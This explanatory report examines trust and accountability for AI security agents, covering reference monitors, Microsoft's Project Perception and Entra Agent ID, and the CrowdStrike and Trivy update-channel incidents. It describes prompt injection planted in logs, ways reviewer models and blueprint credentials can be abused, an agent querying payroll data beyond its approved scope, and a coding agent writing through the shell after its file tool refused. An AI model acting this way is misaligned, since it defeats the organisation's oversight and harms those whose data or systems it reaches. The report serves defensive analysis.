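# Who monitors the monitor: trust and accountability for AI security agents with a view of the whole organisation

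## What AI security agents see, and how trust in them can fail

An AI security agent is software built on a language model that reads an organisation's security data, decides what to do next and, if its owner allows it, changes systems through tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a log search, a database query or a command that disables an account. Organisations use these agents to sort alerts, investigate suspected break-ins and look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Microsoft's Project Perception is one commercial example.

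AI security agents need to see most of the IT estate, which is all the devices, accounts, applications, cloud services and data that an organisation runs. An agent with that view has access to more information than most other software on the network, and often has more privileges too, so the organisation has to decide how far to trust it and for which tasks. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* states that a trusted system "must be trusted for something". For example, an agent may find forgotten accounts reliably but still be a poor choice for deleting them.

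### One company, four sources

A hypothetical company of 1,000 people connects an agent to its staff directory, access-rights system, security logs and purchasing workflow.

The staff directory holds names, job titles, managers and leaving dates. On its own, it reveals little more than an organisation chart. The access-rights system lists the company's identities, meaning the human and machine accounts that its systems recognise, along with each identity's access rights, the permissions to read or change particular things. The company will probably have far more identities than employees, because backup jobs and links between applications need accounts too. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* uses the word "principal" for whatever receives such permissions, and defines it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". If the agent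 shares an account with three administrators, nobody can later tell its actions from theirs.

The security logs contain telemetry, which is the logs, alerts and measurements that systems send to monitoring tools. Telemetry includes the audit log, a record of who did what, to what, and when, which the company keeps for later checking. The purchasing workflow contains the steps that turn an order into a payment, and the roles responsible for raising the order, approving it and releasing the money.

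The directory shows that an accounts clerk left in March. The access-rights system still has a live account in her name, with the right to change the file of approved payments that goes to the bank. The logs show that nobody has signed in to that account for seven months. The workflow shows that the file goes out every Thursday and that nobody checks it after the finance manager approves it. Each system looks in order on its own, and an unused account sets off no alarm. Together, the four records show that anyone who gets hold of an old password could redirect the company's payments.

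The same join shows who can actually approve a payment. Officially, the finance manager approves payments and the purchasing team raises orders. But the manager is on leave, and her deputy, who now holds the approval right, also kept the right to raise orders from his last job. He can therefore do both, which breaks the separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive task so that no single person or program can complete and conceal it.

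An agent that saw only the logs would miss the clerk's account, because it doesn't appear in them. An agent that saw only the access-rights system would find one live account among thousands and could not know that its owner had gone. Broad access is therefore hard to give up, but it also makes the finished map dangerous to keep. Defenders can use the map to decide what to repair, but a thief who gets hold of it needs only one of the routes it shows to remain open. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the designs that correlate telemetry for defenders also serve attackers who want to move from one machine to the next. The worry is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, warned that gathering data and control systems in one computer made it "a uniquely attractive target".

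The usual answer to excessive access is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the rights its task needs. It works less well than usual here, because the task is to look across everything, but it still helps. To find the clerk's account, the agent needs to know who can open the payroll file, but not what anyone earns. Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, describes a financial firm whose agent went beyond what it needed. (A SOC is a security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks.) While investigating a fraudulent email, the agent queried personnel and payroll data to "gather full employee context". Nobody had approved that scope, and an audit uncovered it only afterwards. Patel blames a vague instruction combined with broad access. He neither names the firm nor gives a source, so the story is little more than an illustration, but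 the mechanism is common. He writes that trial accounts tend to start with wide rights "just for testing" and still have them six months later.

### Reading, recommending and changing

The damage an agent can do depends on what it is allowed to do with its findings. It may be allowed only to read the four systems and report that the clerk's account is live, or also to recommend that an administrator disable the account, or to disable the account itself. Patel advises most organisations to stop at recommendation, with a person explicitly approving each step, and to record for every action whether the AI suggested it or carried it out.

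The lines between these levels can blur in practice. An administrator who approves two hundred recommendations a day without opening them has in effect given the agent the power to make changes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, raises the possibility that approvals people click through create only "the illusion of oversight".

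Read access also carries risk. The Frontier Model Forum brief cites a rule of thumb, known to practitioners as the "lethal trifecta", that the danger of a leak rises sharply when one agent has private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The company's agent has private data by design, and it is exposed to untrusted content because logs record whatever a stranger types into a sign-in page. The outside channel is therefore the easiest of the three for the company to remove.

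At every level the agent works through access tokens, digital credentials that let their holder act with an identity's rights without a password. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a forerunner of the token called a "capability", an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to an object. An unforgeable credential can still be stolen. If the system that receives a token checks nothing else, a thief with a copy has the same access as the agent, which is broad for a company-wide agent.

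### Three ways for trust to fail

The agent can be wrong without any attacker involved, because of a bad inference, a vague instruction or a faulty software update. Suppose it disables an account that looks inactive in October, but the account belongs to a program that closes the books once a year. In January, the accounts department cannot close the books.

An outsider can take over the agent or steer it. To take it over, an attacker steals its token or corrupts the software that the vendor (the company that supplies the agent) sends to the deployer (the organisation that runs it). An attacker can steer the agent without breaking in by using prompt injection, which means placing text in data that a language model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker can type the text to the model directly or leave it in a web page, document or email. In the running example,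 a stranger could enter an instruction in place of a username, let the sign-in fail, and wait for the agent to read the failed attempt in the log. The Ghostjacking demonstrations exploited logs in this general way.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places prompt injection in a family of attacks that arise wherever one channel carries both commands and data. In SQL injection, the best-known of these, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database query, and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers prevent this by fixing the structure of the query before the visitor's text goes in. That fix relies on a formal grammar that separates code from data, which natural language lacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes the same argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*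 (December 2025), which treats the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with wide rights that someone without those rights tricks into using them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency as saying it is "very possible" that no one will ever fully remove the weakness.

The remaining failure involves an insider with a legitimate account and a reason to use the agent. He might ask which managers can approve a payment above £50,000 and who covers for them in August. The agent answers correctly, and no hostile text has manipulated it, but it has given the information to someone who should not have it. If the agent uses its own access rights instead of those of the person asking, an employee who cannot open the access-rights system can still read it through the agent.

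Real incidents combine these failures. For example, a vague instruction can leave an agent with permissions that an outsider later exploits. Distinguishing them is still useful because a measure against one failure may do nothing about another, as an older idea in computer security shows.

### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them was malicious and could write programs. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user or program may do. One can draw the list as a grid, with the users and programs down the side, the things they might reach along the top, and the permitted actions in the cells. In the company's grid, the cell where the agent's row meets the bank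 file's column should contain "read permissions" and nothing that would let the agent alter a payment.

Such a mechanism deserves trust, on Anderson's account, only if it meets three requirements:

- It is always invoked, so that no access escapes the check.
- It is tamper-proof.
- It is small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

He applied them to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended that check while most of the operating system ran, even when the operating system was acting for a user, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself also failed as the monitor, because it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

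Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder published eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Levchenko (2017), in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security, still showed students the original page four decades later. Some of the principles restate Anderson, such as keeping the mechanism small and simple and checking every access to every object. Another is least privilege, which has a benefit people tend to forget. If few programs hold a right, investigators have fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses it. "Fail-safe defaults" means refusing access unless it has been explicitly permitted. Under that rule, the agent in Patel's story could not have reached payroll merely because nobody had thought to forbid it. "Separation of privilege" requires two keys in different hands, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough. Separation of duties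 rests on the same reasoning, which applies to an agent as well as to a deputy finance manager.

### The agent against Anderson's requirements

Suppose the company relies on its agent to guard the payment file. The agent, as described, is not always invoked, because it reads logs after the event and the file goes to the bank on Thursday whether or not the agent has looked. Engineers can fix this by making every change to the file wait for the agent's approval, which would add some delay and expense. Partial fixes, however, are misleading. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine. In one product, the file tool refused to write outside the permitted folder, but the model wrote the file anyway through the command line in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. The check worked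 for the file tool but did not cover the command line. Coding agents are not security agents, but both act through collections of tools.

Tamper-proofing is harder because even if the company locks the agent's program files, anyone who can write a line into a log can still influence its behaviour. That line enters the model by the same route as the company's own rules. Li and colleagues conclude that rules written in the prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements. They judge that training a model to rank its owner's instructions above other text partly meets the requirement on bypassing but fails those on tampering and verification.

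Anderson would accept only a monitor far smaller than GCOS III. Large language models have billions of numerical parameters, and no one can work out from them what a model will do on every input. A smaller model could not be verified either, because there is no exact specification of good judgement to check it against. The agent can in principle always be invoked, but it cannot meet the other two requirements.

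Patel recommends treating an agent like a capable but fallible new hire. The comparison is partly fair, since human guards don't meet these standards either. People take bribes, and nobody has verified a person. But employees rarely obey a sentence they come across in a log file, and they can lose their jobs over a mistake. An employee who misjudges dormant accounts also doesn't usually disable four hundred of them in a single morning.

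It is better to put a separate monitor between the agent and the systems it touches than to rely on the agent as the monitor. *Tether* (2026) observes that many products use a second language model for this and have it review each command before it runs. The second model has part of the same problem. In the products that Li and colleagues examined, it received text that the agent under review controlled, which might be used to trick it into approving a harmful action. The researchers did not test this, so the weakness is argued rather than demonstrated. They did find that the reviewing models blocked the action in all ten tests where their own replies failed.

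*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that contains no model. It is a fixed function that takes each intercepted action and returns "allow" or "deny". The proof that it enforces its rules assumes nothing about how the agent behaves, but it does assume that every action passes through the monitor and that the monitor receives a correct description of what the action does. Such a description is easy to produce for "disable account 4417" but can be very hard to produce for "run this script", and *Tether* lists the ambiguity of such commands among the main obstacles for agents that work at a command line.

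Anderson argued that programs that skip access checks become part of the security apparatus, so they must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. A language-model agent is neither, which is a reason not to exempt a security agent from them, even if a company in a hurry believes security software needs to act freely.

Even a perfect monitor can only check whether an action is permitted. It would stop a steered agent from altering the bank file, but it would let the agent disable the year-end account if the agent has the right to disable accounts. It would also let an authorised employee ask who covers for whom in August. To guard against these last two failures, the company needs evidence of the agent's behaviour before granting it rights, and afterwards a record that neither the agent nor the employee can rewrite.

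## Microsoft's Project Perception: one shared picture of identities, assets and risks

Project Perception is a commercial Microsoft product that joins records in the way that exposed the clerk's account. It combines records from across an organisation's IT estate into one picture for teams of AI security agents, which look for weaknesses, investigate them and help to fix them. Microsoft announced the system on 27 July 2026 and opened a public preview on 3 August. At its Ignite conference on 17 November, it presented the product as Microsoft Perception, with several of the agents generally available. Most of the evidence comes from Microsoft's own descriptions, which analysts and journalists have relayed and sometimes questioned. This evidence is good for understanding how the product is designed, but it gives only weak support for claims about its results.

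### From a signal to a change in a live system

Microsoft's July announcement, *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, describes six layers: sensors, context, models, a harness, agents and actuators. The harness is the software that coordinates the models and agents. An actuator turns an agent's decision into a change, such as a disabled account or a new firewall rule.

Suppose somebody signs in to the departed clerk's account at three in the morning. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, records the sign-in. If the intruder then moves to a company laptop, Defender for Endpoint, the sensor installed on each computer, records which programs run there. The system takes in both records, along with data from Sentinel, which collects logs, and Azure Resource Manager, which controls cloud resources. It also takes data from other companies' products, through more than 500 connectors, according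 to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*. Microsoft says its own and partner sources supply a total of over 165 trillion signals a day.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* quotes Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, telling the launch audience that an agent working on the raw data "would be very slow and you would get terrible results". Microsoft therefore puts a layer called the security context between the sensors and the agents. It is a continuously updated representation of the organisation's assets, identities, relationships, risks and activity.

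Microsoft's diagram of this layer includes an identity graph, an exposure graph and an attack graph. A graph here is a searchable set of points with links between them. Microsoft does not define the three graphs in its announcement, but the terms have customary meanings in security. An identity graph would link the clerk's account to its groups, and those groups to the file of approved payments. An exposure graph would mark weak spots, such as a password that has not changed in a year. An attack graph would combine these facts into a route from the old password through the live account to the payments file. An agent can read that route in a few lines, whereas the logs behind it might run to millions. Microsoft calls the result "token-efficient", meaning tokens as the fragments of text that a model processes, not access tokens.

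The agents form three teams. Red agents look for routes an attacker could take, blue agents investigate and decide which findings matter, and green agents repair and strengthen. *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* (Montenegro, 2026) describes an orchestrator agent that assigns the work and a message bus that carries context between agents. In the example, a red agent would confirm that the clerk's account leads to the payment file. A blue agent would connect that finding with the 3 a.m. sign-in and judge it urgent. A green agent would propose disabling the account, a person would approve, and Entra ID would make the change.

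Microsoft has disclosed least about that final step. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft's Latest Security Play*, noted that officials at the launch gave no specifics on how actuators work. Forrester's *Microsoft's Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* adds that the first demonstrations dealt only with web applications. There the green agents could write a fix and open a pull request, a proposed code change that developers can inspect before they accept it. Software teams have used this review stage for years, but an instruction to disable an account has no such stage unless somebody builds one.

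The November release followed a similar order. Microsoft first released the agents that mostly read and recommend, and kept in preview the functions closest to altering a live system. Business Standard lists agents for sorting alerts, investigating attacks, writing detection rules, analysing threats, reconnaissance and ranking weaknesses as generally available. The Risk Reduction Agent was still in preview, as was "vulnerability shielding", which temporarily changes network access or permissions around a system that has no software fix yet.

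### What Microsoft documents and what it asserts

United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of the product documentation. Each agent has an assigned identity and permissions, and role-based controls determine which employees may deploy, configure or use it. A session records the agent's activity and recommendations, along with any approvals and human interventions. A user can read the agent's reasoning, approve or reject a recommendation, suggest an alternative, or stop the session. A customer can test whether each of these features exists and works.

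Other statements are harder to test. On the preview's product page, *Project Perception*, Microsoft promised that governance would keep every decision "scoped, traceable, and replayable". "Replayable" could mean that an investigator can review a saved session to see what an agent did, or that running the same case again produces the same decision. A second run may produce a different answer because, as Forrester points out, agents are nondeterministic and can take different paths and give different responses. Only a repeatable decision would let an investigator test why the agent chose as it did.

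The same page promises human sign-off on "every high-impact action". Security teams decide which actions need approval, according to Business Standard, and a playbook, a preset sequence of work for the agents, can start automatically when an incident meets conditions the organisation has set. The protection therefore depends on which actions the customer chooses. A security team could reasonably class disabling one dormant account as low-impact. If each action is assessed separately, an agent could then disable four hundred accounts in a morning without asking anyone.

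On its page for the renamed product, Microsoft also describes the green agents' authority in two ways, writing first that they "remediate and harden" and further down, in the questions and answers, that they "recommend actions". A buyer needs to know which is true of each agent and each type of change. Montenegro sees a commercial tension behind this, because the product's value lies in autonomous action, and that is where Microsoft keeps a person in the loop for now. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* quotes Microsoft's warning, in its 2026 Digital Defense Report, that too much reliance on human review is "a systemic risk".

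The performance figure in Microsoft's announcement is for MDASH, a related Microsoft system that looks for flaws in program code, rather than for Perception. Microsoft reported that MDASH scored about 96% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software vulnerabilities. This is an "any-crash" score, which means the system gets credit for an input that crashes the software through any flaw, whether already known or new. Finding such inputs is a useful skill for a red agent, but the score doesn't measure whether a blue agent ranks risks sensibly or whether a green agent would disable the account that closes the books in January. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) also distinguishes MDASH from Perception, and suggests that customers measure the share of recommendations that people have to correct.

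United Nations University observed in early August, when the preview was only days old, that Microsoft had published no record of how the controls behave when an agent is wrong or manipulated. It is unclear how many outsiders could have tested the controls at that point. Microsoft called the preview public, Forrester described it as private and limited to a select group, and Foley wrote that it was for customers already testing MDASH. Microsoft has run a controlled trial with administrators, but it tested a narrower agent that advises on sign-in rules.

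### How Entra Agent ID identifies an agent

A session record is useful only if the name in it belongs to one agent. Microsoft names agents through Entra Agent ID, which it first previewed in May 2025 and expanded that November, as ITPro's *Microsoft opens up Entra Agent ID preview with new AI features* reported. It gives an agent an identity separate from those of the people who use it. This solves the problem of three administrators and an agent sharing one account, but only if the company using the agent issues the separate identities.

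Entra already had service principals, which are accounts for applications rather than people. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) explains that agent identities use the same infrastructure, with new objects and sign-in procedures on top. The most important new object is the blueprint, a template for agents of one kind. The blueprint holds the credentials, and the identities created from it, called its children, hold the access rights.

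An agent obtains access in three steps:

1. The agent's software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and asks to act as one particular child.
2. Entra issues an access token for that child.
3. The software presents the token to, say, the log store, which allows whatever that child has the right to do.

This arrangement lets a company with 20 similar agents protect and renew one credential instead of 20, while still giving each agent different rights and a different name in the audit log. There is also no password to guess, because an agent identity uses only access tokens, as Petri's *AI Agents vs. Identity* explains.

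An agent's rights can also differ in how long they last. Microsoft's documentation for Microsoft 365 distinguishes three patterns. An agent may act on behalf of a user, with access that lasts only for the request. It may act as an application, within permissions somebody has granted it. Or it may have its own user identity and take part in Teams chats and shared documents. Microsoft describes this last type of access as "persistent, accumulative". People share files with the agent for one project and forget to withdraw access afterwards, as they do with human colleagues.

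Entra also blocks agents from receiving many of the most powerful roles and permissions, and an administrator cannot override the block by consenting. Microsoft reasons that powers such as managing users or roles assume "a human administrator with careful intent", and that an unrestrained agent might delete users or change security settings. The block offers some protection because it lies outside the model, so no prompt can change it. However, Microsoft expects the list of permitted roles to change, so customers have to recheck it periodically.

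Such a limit is awkward for a security agent, because disabling the clerk's account is a way of managing users. If the block covers that power, a green agent cannot disable the account itself and has to hand the task to a person or to another Microsoft service with the necessary right. Handing it to another service would deserve close attention, since an agent that can instruct a powerful service has, in effect, some of that service's power.

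### One blueprint, twenty children and a stolen credential

Compass Security recommends asking who controls agent identities, how they authenticate and what they can access. The answers matter most when someone takes over a blueprint. Suppose the hypothetical company creates 20 agents from one blueprint, and a thief finds the blueprint's credential in a shared folder where a developer accidentally left it. Microsoft may organise Perception's own agents differently.

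| Children | What they may do | What the thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Read logs, the staff directory and access rights, as applications | All of it, at once |
| 5 | Act only on behalf of the employee who is asking | Nothing until the thief also controls an employee's session |
| 2 | Use their own user identities in chats and shared files | Everything colleagues have ever shared with them |
| 1 | Cut a computer off from the network, as an application | The power to cut off any computer it covers |

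The thief can immediately act as 15 of the 20 agents. The company may have applied least privilege to each one, so that no single agent can both read the access rights and disconnect a computer. That protects the company against a mistake by any one agent, but not against the thief, who can ask for a token for each child in turn and combine all their rights.

If each agent had its own credential and the thief found one at random, he would have a 1 in 20 chance of being able to disconnect computers, whereas with the shared blueprint he is certain to be able to. The company can get most of that protection by giving the disconnecting agent its own blueprint. The thief would then have 14 agents to choose from, none of which could take a computer offline. He could still read the whole map of who can reach the payment file, so the company may want to divide the agents that read it among separate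 blueprints as well.

The thief still can't get the blocked Entra roles, because no child could hold them in the first place. But Entra's list would not cover a right to release payments that the purchasing software grants in its own settings, and the thief would inherit that right if any child held it.

An attacker may not need to steal anything either. Anyone with permission to add a credential to the blueprint can add their own and use it in the same way, leaving the original in place. The design allows this without any software flaw. The company should therefore guard control of a blueprint as strictly as the most powerful right held by any of its children. This is easy to neglect when the person in charge of the blueprint thinks of it as part of a routine reporting tool.

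The audit log will show that agent 20 disconnected the finance department's computers, although the thief used the agent's identity and its software did nothing. To discover this, an investigator would have to compare the log with the agent's session records and notice that no session matches. The company can stop the thief by replacing the blueprint's credential, but this also interrupts all 20 agents until their software receives the new one. Tokens he has already obtained may keep working until they expire.

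### Agents as insiders

On 19 October Microsoft announced changes that bear on this example. In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, Abdo (2026), the company's vice-president for identity, presented tools for containing the risk from an organisation's own agents. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* quotes his central principle: "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority." He argues that the controls must sit outside the model, where it cannot bypass or tamper with them. Both conditions are among the three requirements for a reference monitor that Anderson set out in 1972.

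One of the new tools, Dynamic Permissions, gives an agent authority only for an approved task and only while it lasts. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) reports that the policies also prevent an agent from obtaining authority its user lacks, which would close one route to misuse by insiders. Limiting authority to the task would also reduce what the thief gains. If each of the 15 exposed agents held its rights for one hour a day instead of permanently, on average fewer than one would hold them at any moment. This benefit would disappear if the thief could start an approved task.

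Another tool, Dynamic Agent Risk, continuously scores each agent based on its configuration, the resources it can reach and signs that it is drifting from what its user intended. A companion feature tightens the agent's restrictions as the score rises. In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses encounters suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its task. The system removes its permission to approve expenses but still lets it review them. If the risk keeps rising, the system can isolate or stop the agent. Business Standard reported in November that some of the new capabilities were still in limited preview.

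The new Guardian Agents investigate these changes in risk and recommend or apply containment. The Indian Express article *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* describes teams of blue and green agents that supervise every action of every other agent. It also quotes Gallot saying that frontier models, "regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted", and that agents may "collude with other agents". Her warning also applies to the Guardian Agents, because Perception runs partly on frontier models.

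Microsoft responds by surrounding the models with deterministic controls, fixed rules that always give the same result. Whether that is enough depends on what a guardian may change. If it can only narrow another agent's permissions, the fixed limits still hold when an attacker fools it, and the company is no worse off than without it. If it can also restore or widen permissions, an attacker who fools it could gain access. Narrowing carries its own risk, since an attacker might get the guardian to stop a healthy agent by planting alarming text in front of that agent.

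### One picture from one vendor

The case for a single shared picture is strong, as the clerk's account showed. Techzine argues that responding faster to AI-assisted attacks requires more context, which in turn requires components that integrate well. Forrester expects agents to do better when the underlying platform's view is more complete and coherent. A company that buys its components from four vendors has to build the integrations itself, and each integration needs an account with its own access rights. Agents that share one picture also don't lose time to conflicting information about whether the clerk still works there.

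But agreement of that sort is weak evidence. Suppose three agents check the same claim, and each is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about once in a thousand cases. If they all rely on the same directory entry, and it is wrong one time in ten, they will all be wrong that often. Montenegro is right to ask whether the data underneath Perception matches reality, because the system's red, blue and green agents all start from the same context. When a blue agent confirms a red agent's finding by reading the same graph, the confirmation is weaker evidence than it appears.

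The problem grows when one vendor supplies the sensors, the shared picture, the agents and the record of what the agents did. Suppose a faulty sensor fails to report the sign-in to the clerk's account. The identity graph then shows the account as dormant, the blue agent finds nothing to investigate, and the session record accurately shows that it found nothing. All four sources are consistent, so a reviewer who consults only them cannot discover the fault.

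Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the argument for its tools. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) relays TechCrunch's criticism that the company's position is self-serving, because Microsoft invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, builds its own models and wants customers to buy security tools from it rather than from the laboratories. That motive does not make the argument wrong. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, sensibly wants to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it. The same principle applies to Microsoft, which supplies both one of Perception's models, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, and the harness that governs the agents.

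A customer that switched from Perception to Google's AI Threat Defense would still depend on one platform for much of its defence. Infosecurity Magazine compares Perception to Google's platform, which was released two months earlier with its own red, blue and green agents from the security company Wiz. United Nations University warns that such dependence may make a platform harder to leave. Connectors reduce the reliance on Microsoft's sensors, since data from another manufacturer's firewall can contradict data from a Microsoft sensor. TechRepublic advises companies with systems from several vendors to confirm which telemetry and which actions work outside Microsoft's products.

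The shared picture is probably worth having for most organisations, and the record is the first part to move out of the vendor's control. Microsoft has announced an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations, under which outsiders should be able to verify independently what an AI system did. Without waiting for it, a customer can send the session records and the underlying sign-in logs to storage that Microsoft does not administer, and have someone compare them with a source that Microsoft does not supply. The missing entries in the audit log of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, are a practical reason to do this.

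## Faults and attacks through the update channel: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Trivy in 2026

Vendors keep updating security software after an organisation installs it, because attackers change their methods. The vendor sends new versions, detection rules and settings over the internet, and the product often installs them automatically. A deployer that trusts such a product therefore also trusts whatever the vendor sends later, and whatever anyone else manages to send in the vendor's name.

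In July 2024 a faulty update file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. In March 2026 attackers put code that steals passwords and keys into Trivy, a free scanner that software developers use to find known weaknesses. Both cases are good evidence about update channels, which AI security agents also have, because the companies published detailed engineering reports. Neither case is informative about how language models behave, because both tools are conventional software and no AI agent's misjudgement caused either failure.

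### How a faulty file passed CrowdStrike's checks

CrowdStrike's Falcon puts a sensor on each computer to detect and block attacks. The company releases new versions of the sensor's code and, between releases, sends smaller files of detection rules so that the sensor can recognise new kinds of attack without a code change. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these rule files, Channel File 291, crashed the computers.

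Each rule in such a file has numbered fields. A field holds either a pattern, which the sensor compares with something it has observed, or a wildcard, which matches anything. In February 2024, sensor version 7.11 introduced a new type of rule for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The definition of this rule type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 observations to compare with them.

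The mismatch survived every check until July:

1. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases on the new form. All of them had a wildcard in field 21, so the sensor never needed the missing observation.
2. The form passed a stress test, and CrowdStrike released several rules to customers without trouble. These also had wildcards in field 21.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in field 21. The Content Validator, a program that checks rule files before release, assumed that the sensor would supply 21 observations and passed the file.
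4. On customers' computers, the sensor looked in memory for a twenty-first observation and found whatever happened to lie after the twentieth. It treated this as the address of some data. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

The validator compared the rules with an incorrect description of the sensor. Loading the finished file on one test computer would have exposed the fault, because the crash came the next time Windows notified the sensor of named-pipe activity.

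CrowdStrike's report accurately describes these rule files as "configuration data; it is not code", but the distinction affected how much testing the files received. A Microsoft certification programme tests each new version of the sensor with the rule files that exist at the time. A file written five months later gets no such test, although it can change what the certified sensor does.

### Why the crash was so severe

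The sensor did this work in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware for every other program. If an ordinary program tries to read an invalid memory address, Windows can close it and leave the rest running, but the same mistake in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

Security companies run sensors in the kernel because from there a sensor can see programs start and files change across the whole system, and can block a harmful file before it reaches the disk. CrowdStrike also loads its kernel component early in the start-up process, to catch malicious software that launches before ordinary programs. This probably made recovery harder, since a computer that restarted would load the sensor and the faulty file again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were caught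 in such restart loops.

The day after the outage, Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had been affected. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that provide critical services, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July. Its *Tech Analysis* says that attackers could not have used the fault to run their own code or gain extra rights.

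### The repairs, and the move out of the kernel

CrowdStrike corrected the number of observations and made the sensor check that an entry exists before reading it. It also began testing every new rule. Before, it had stress-tested only one sample rule for each type of form. These changes address this fault and similar ones.

Staged rollout protects against faults that nobody has foreseen. The vendor first sends an update to a small group of computers, watches the telemetry, and then sends the update to a larger group or withdraws it. CrowdStrike now does this with its rule files. If the first group had contained 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and the company had stopped there, the fault would have hit only 85,000 computers.

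CrowdStrike also gave customers control over where and when they receive rule files. A hospital can update its office computers first and its ward computers a day later. The company hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its quality process. Both firms had only just started when CrowdStrike published its report.

To make such faults less destructive, Microsoft (2024) announced that security companies in its partner programme would have to release all product updates gradually and monitor them for harm. It also began building a way for their products to work outside the kernel. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected partners a private preview that July, and the Windows Endpoint Security Platform became generally available for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

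With this platform, a security product runs as an ordinary program. Windows sends it relevant events and blocks actions at its request. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* reports that the first version covers files, running programs, the Registry (which stores Windows settings) and the Object Manager, which handles other system resources. Microsoft published a timetable for eight vendors, but the old kernel drivers will not disappear at once. CrowdStrike is among the companies that worked on the platform.

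The platform limits the effects of a crash, but it cannot correct a wrong rule, as ilSoftware.it points out. A product running outside the kernel can still block the payroll program by mistake. This limit matters more for AI security agents because their power comes mainly from their access rights, so an agent can disable four hundred accounts without running in the kernel.

### How attackers altered Trivy

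Trivy, by contrast, reached many of its users through their build systems, the automated services that assemble, test and publish software. A build system needs secrets to do this, such as a key to the company's cloud account or a token for publishing new versions. Many developers also have it run Trivy to catch known weaknesses before release. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, they can do so with two ready-made components: setup-trivy, which installs the scanner, and trivy-action, which runs it.

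Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the incident report of the company behind Trivy, traces the attack to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system and stole a privileged token. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* dates the theft to 27 February and links the token to aqua-bot, an automated account with rights over Aqua's code on GitHub.

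The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but the replacement took a few days, according to the maintainers' advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026). During that time the attackers could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets.

The attackers struck again on 19 March, this time by moving tags. A tag is a readable label, such as 0.34.2, that points to one exact state of the code, and anyone with sufficient rights can repoint it. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action and all seven of setup-trivy. (Aqua's report also gives 75 for trivy-action in a passage based on another company's analysis, but its timeline and the advisory both give 76.) A build that had used the same tag for years now fetched different code, although the company running it had changed nothing. The attackers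 also copied the authors' names, dates and descriptions from the original versions.

They also used aqua-bot to trigger the project's normal release process and publish a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. Aqua says its team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, but the times in the advisory show that some altered components remained available for longer.

| Altered component | Available (UTC, 2026) | Duration |
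|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 to about 21:42 | about 3 hours |
| setup-trivy | 19 March, about 17:43 to 21:44 | about 4 hours |
| trivy-action | 19 March, about 17:43, to 20 March, about 05:40 | about 12 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | 22 March, 15:43, to 23 March, about 01:40 | about 10 hours |

The attackers published the last two versions with separately stolen credentials for Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) gives nearly the same end time, 01:36.

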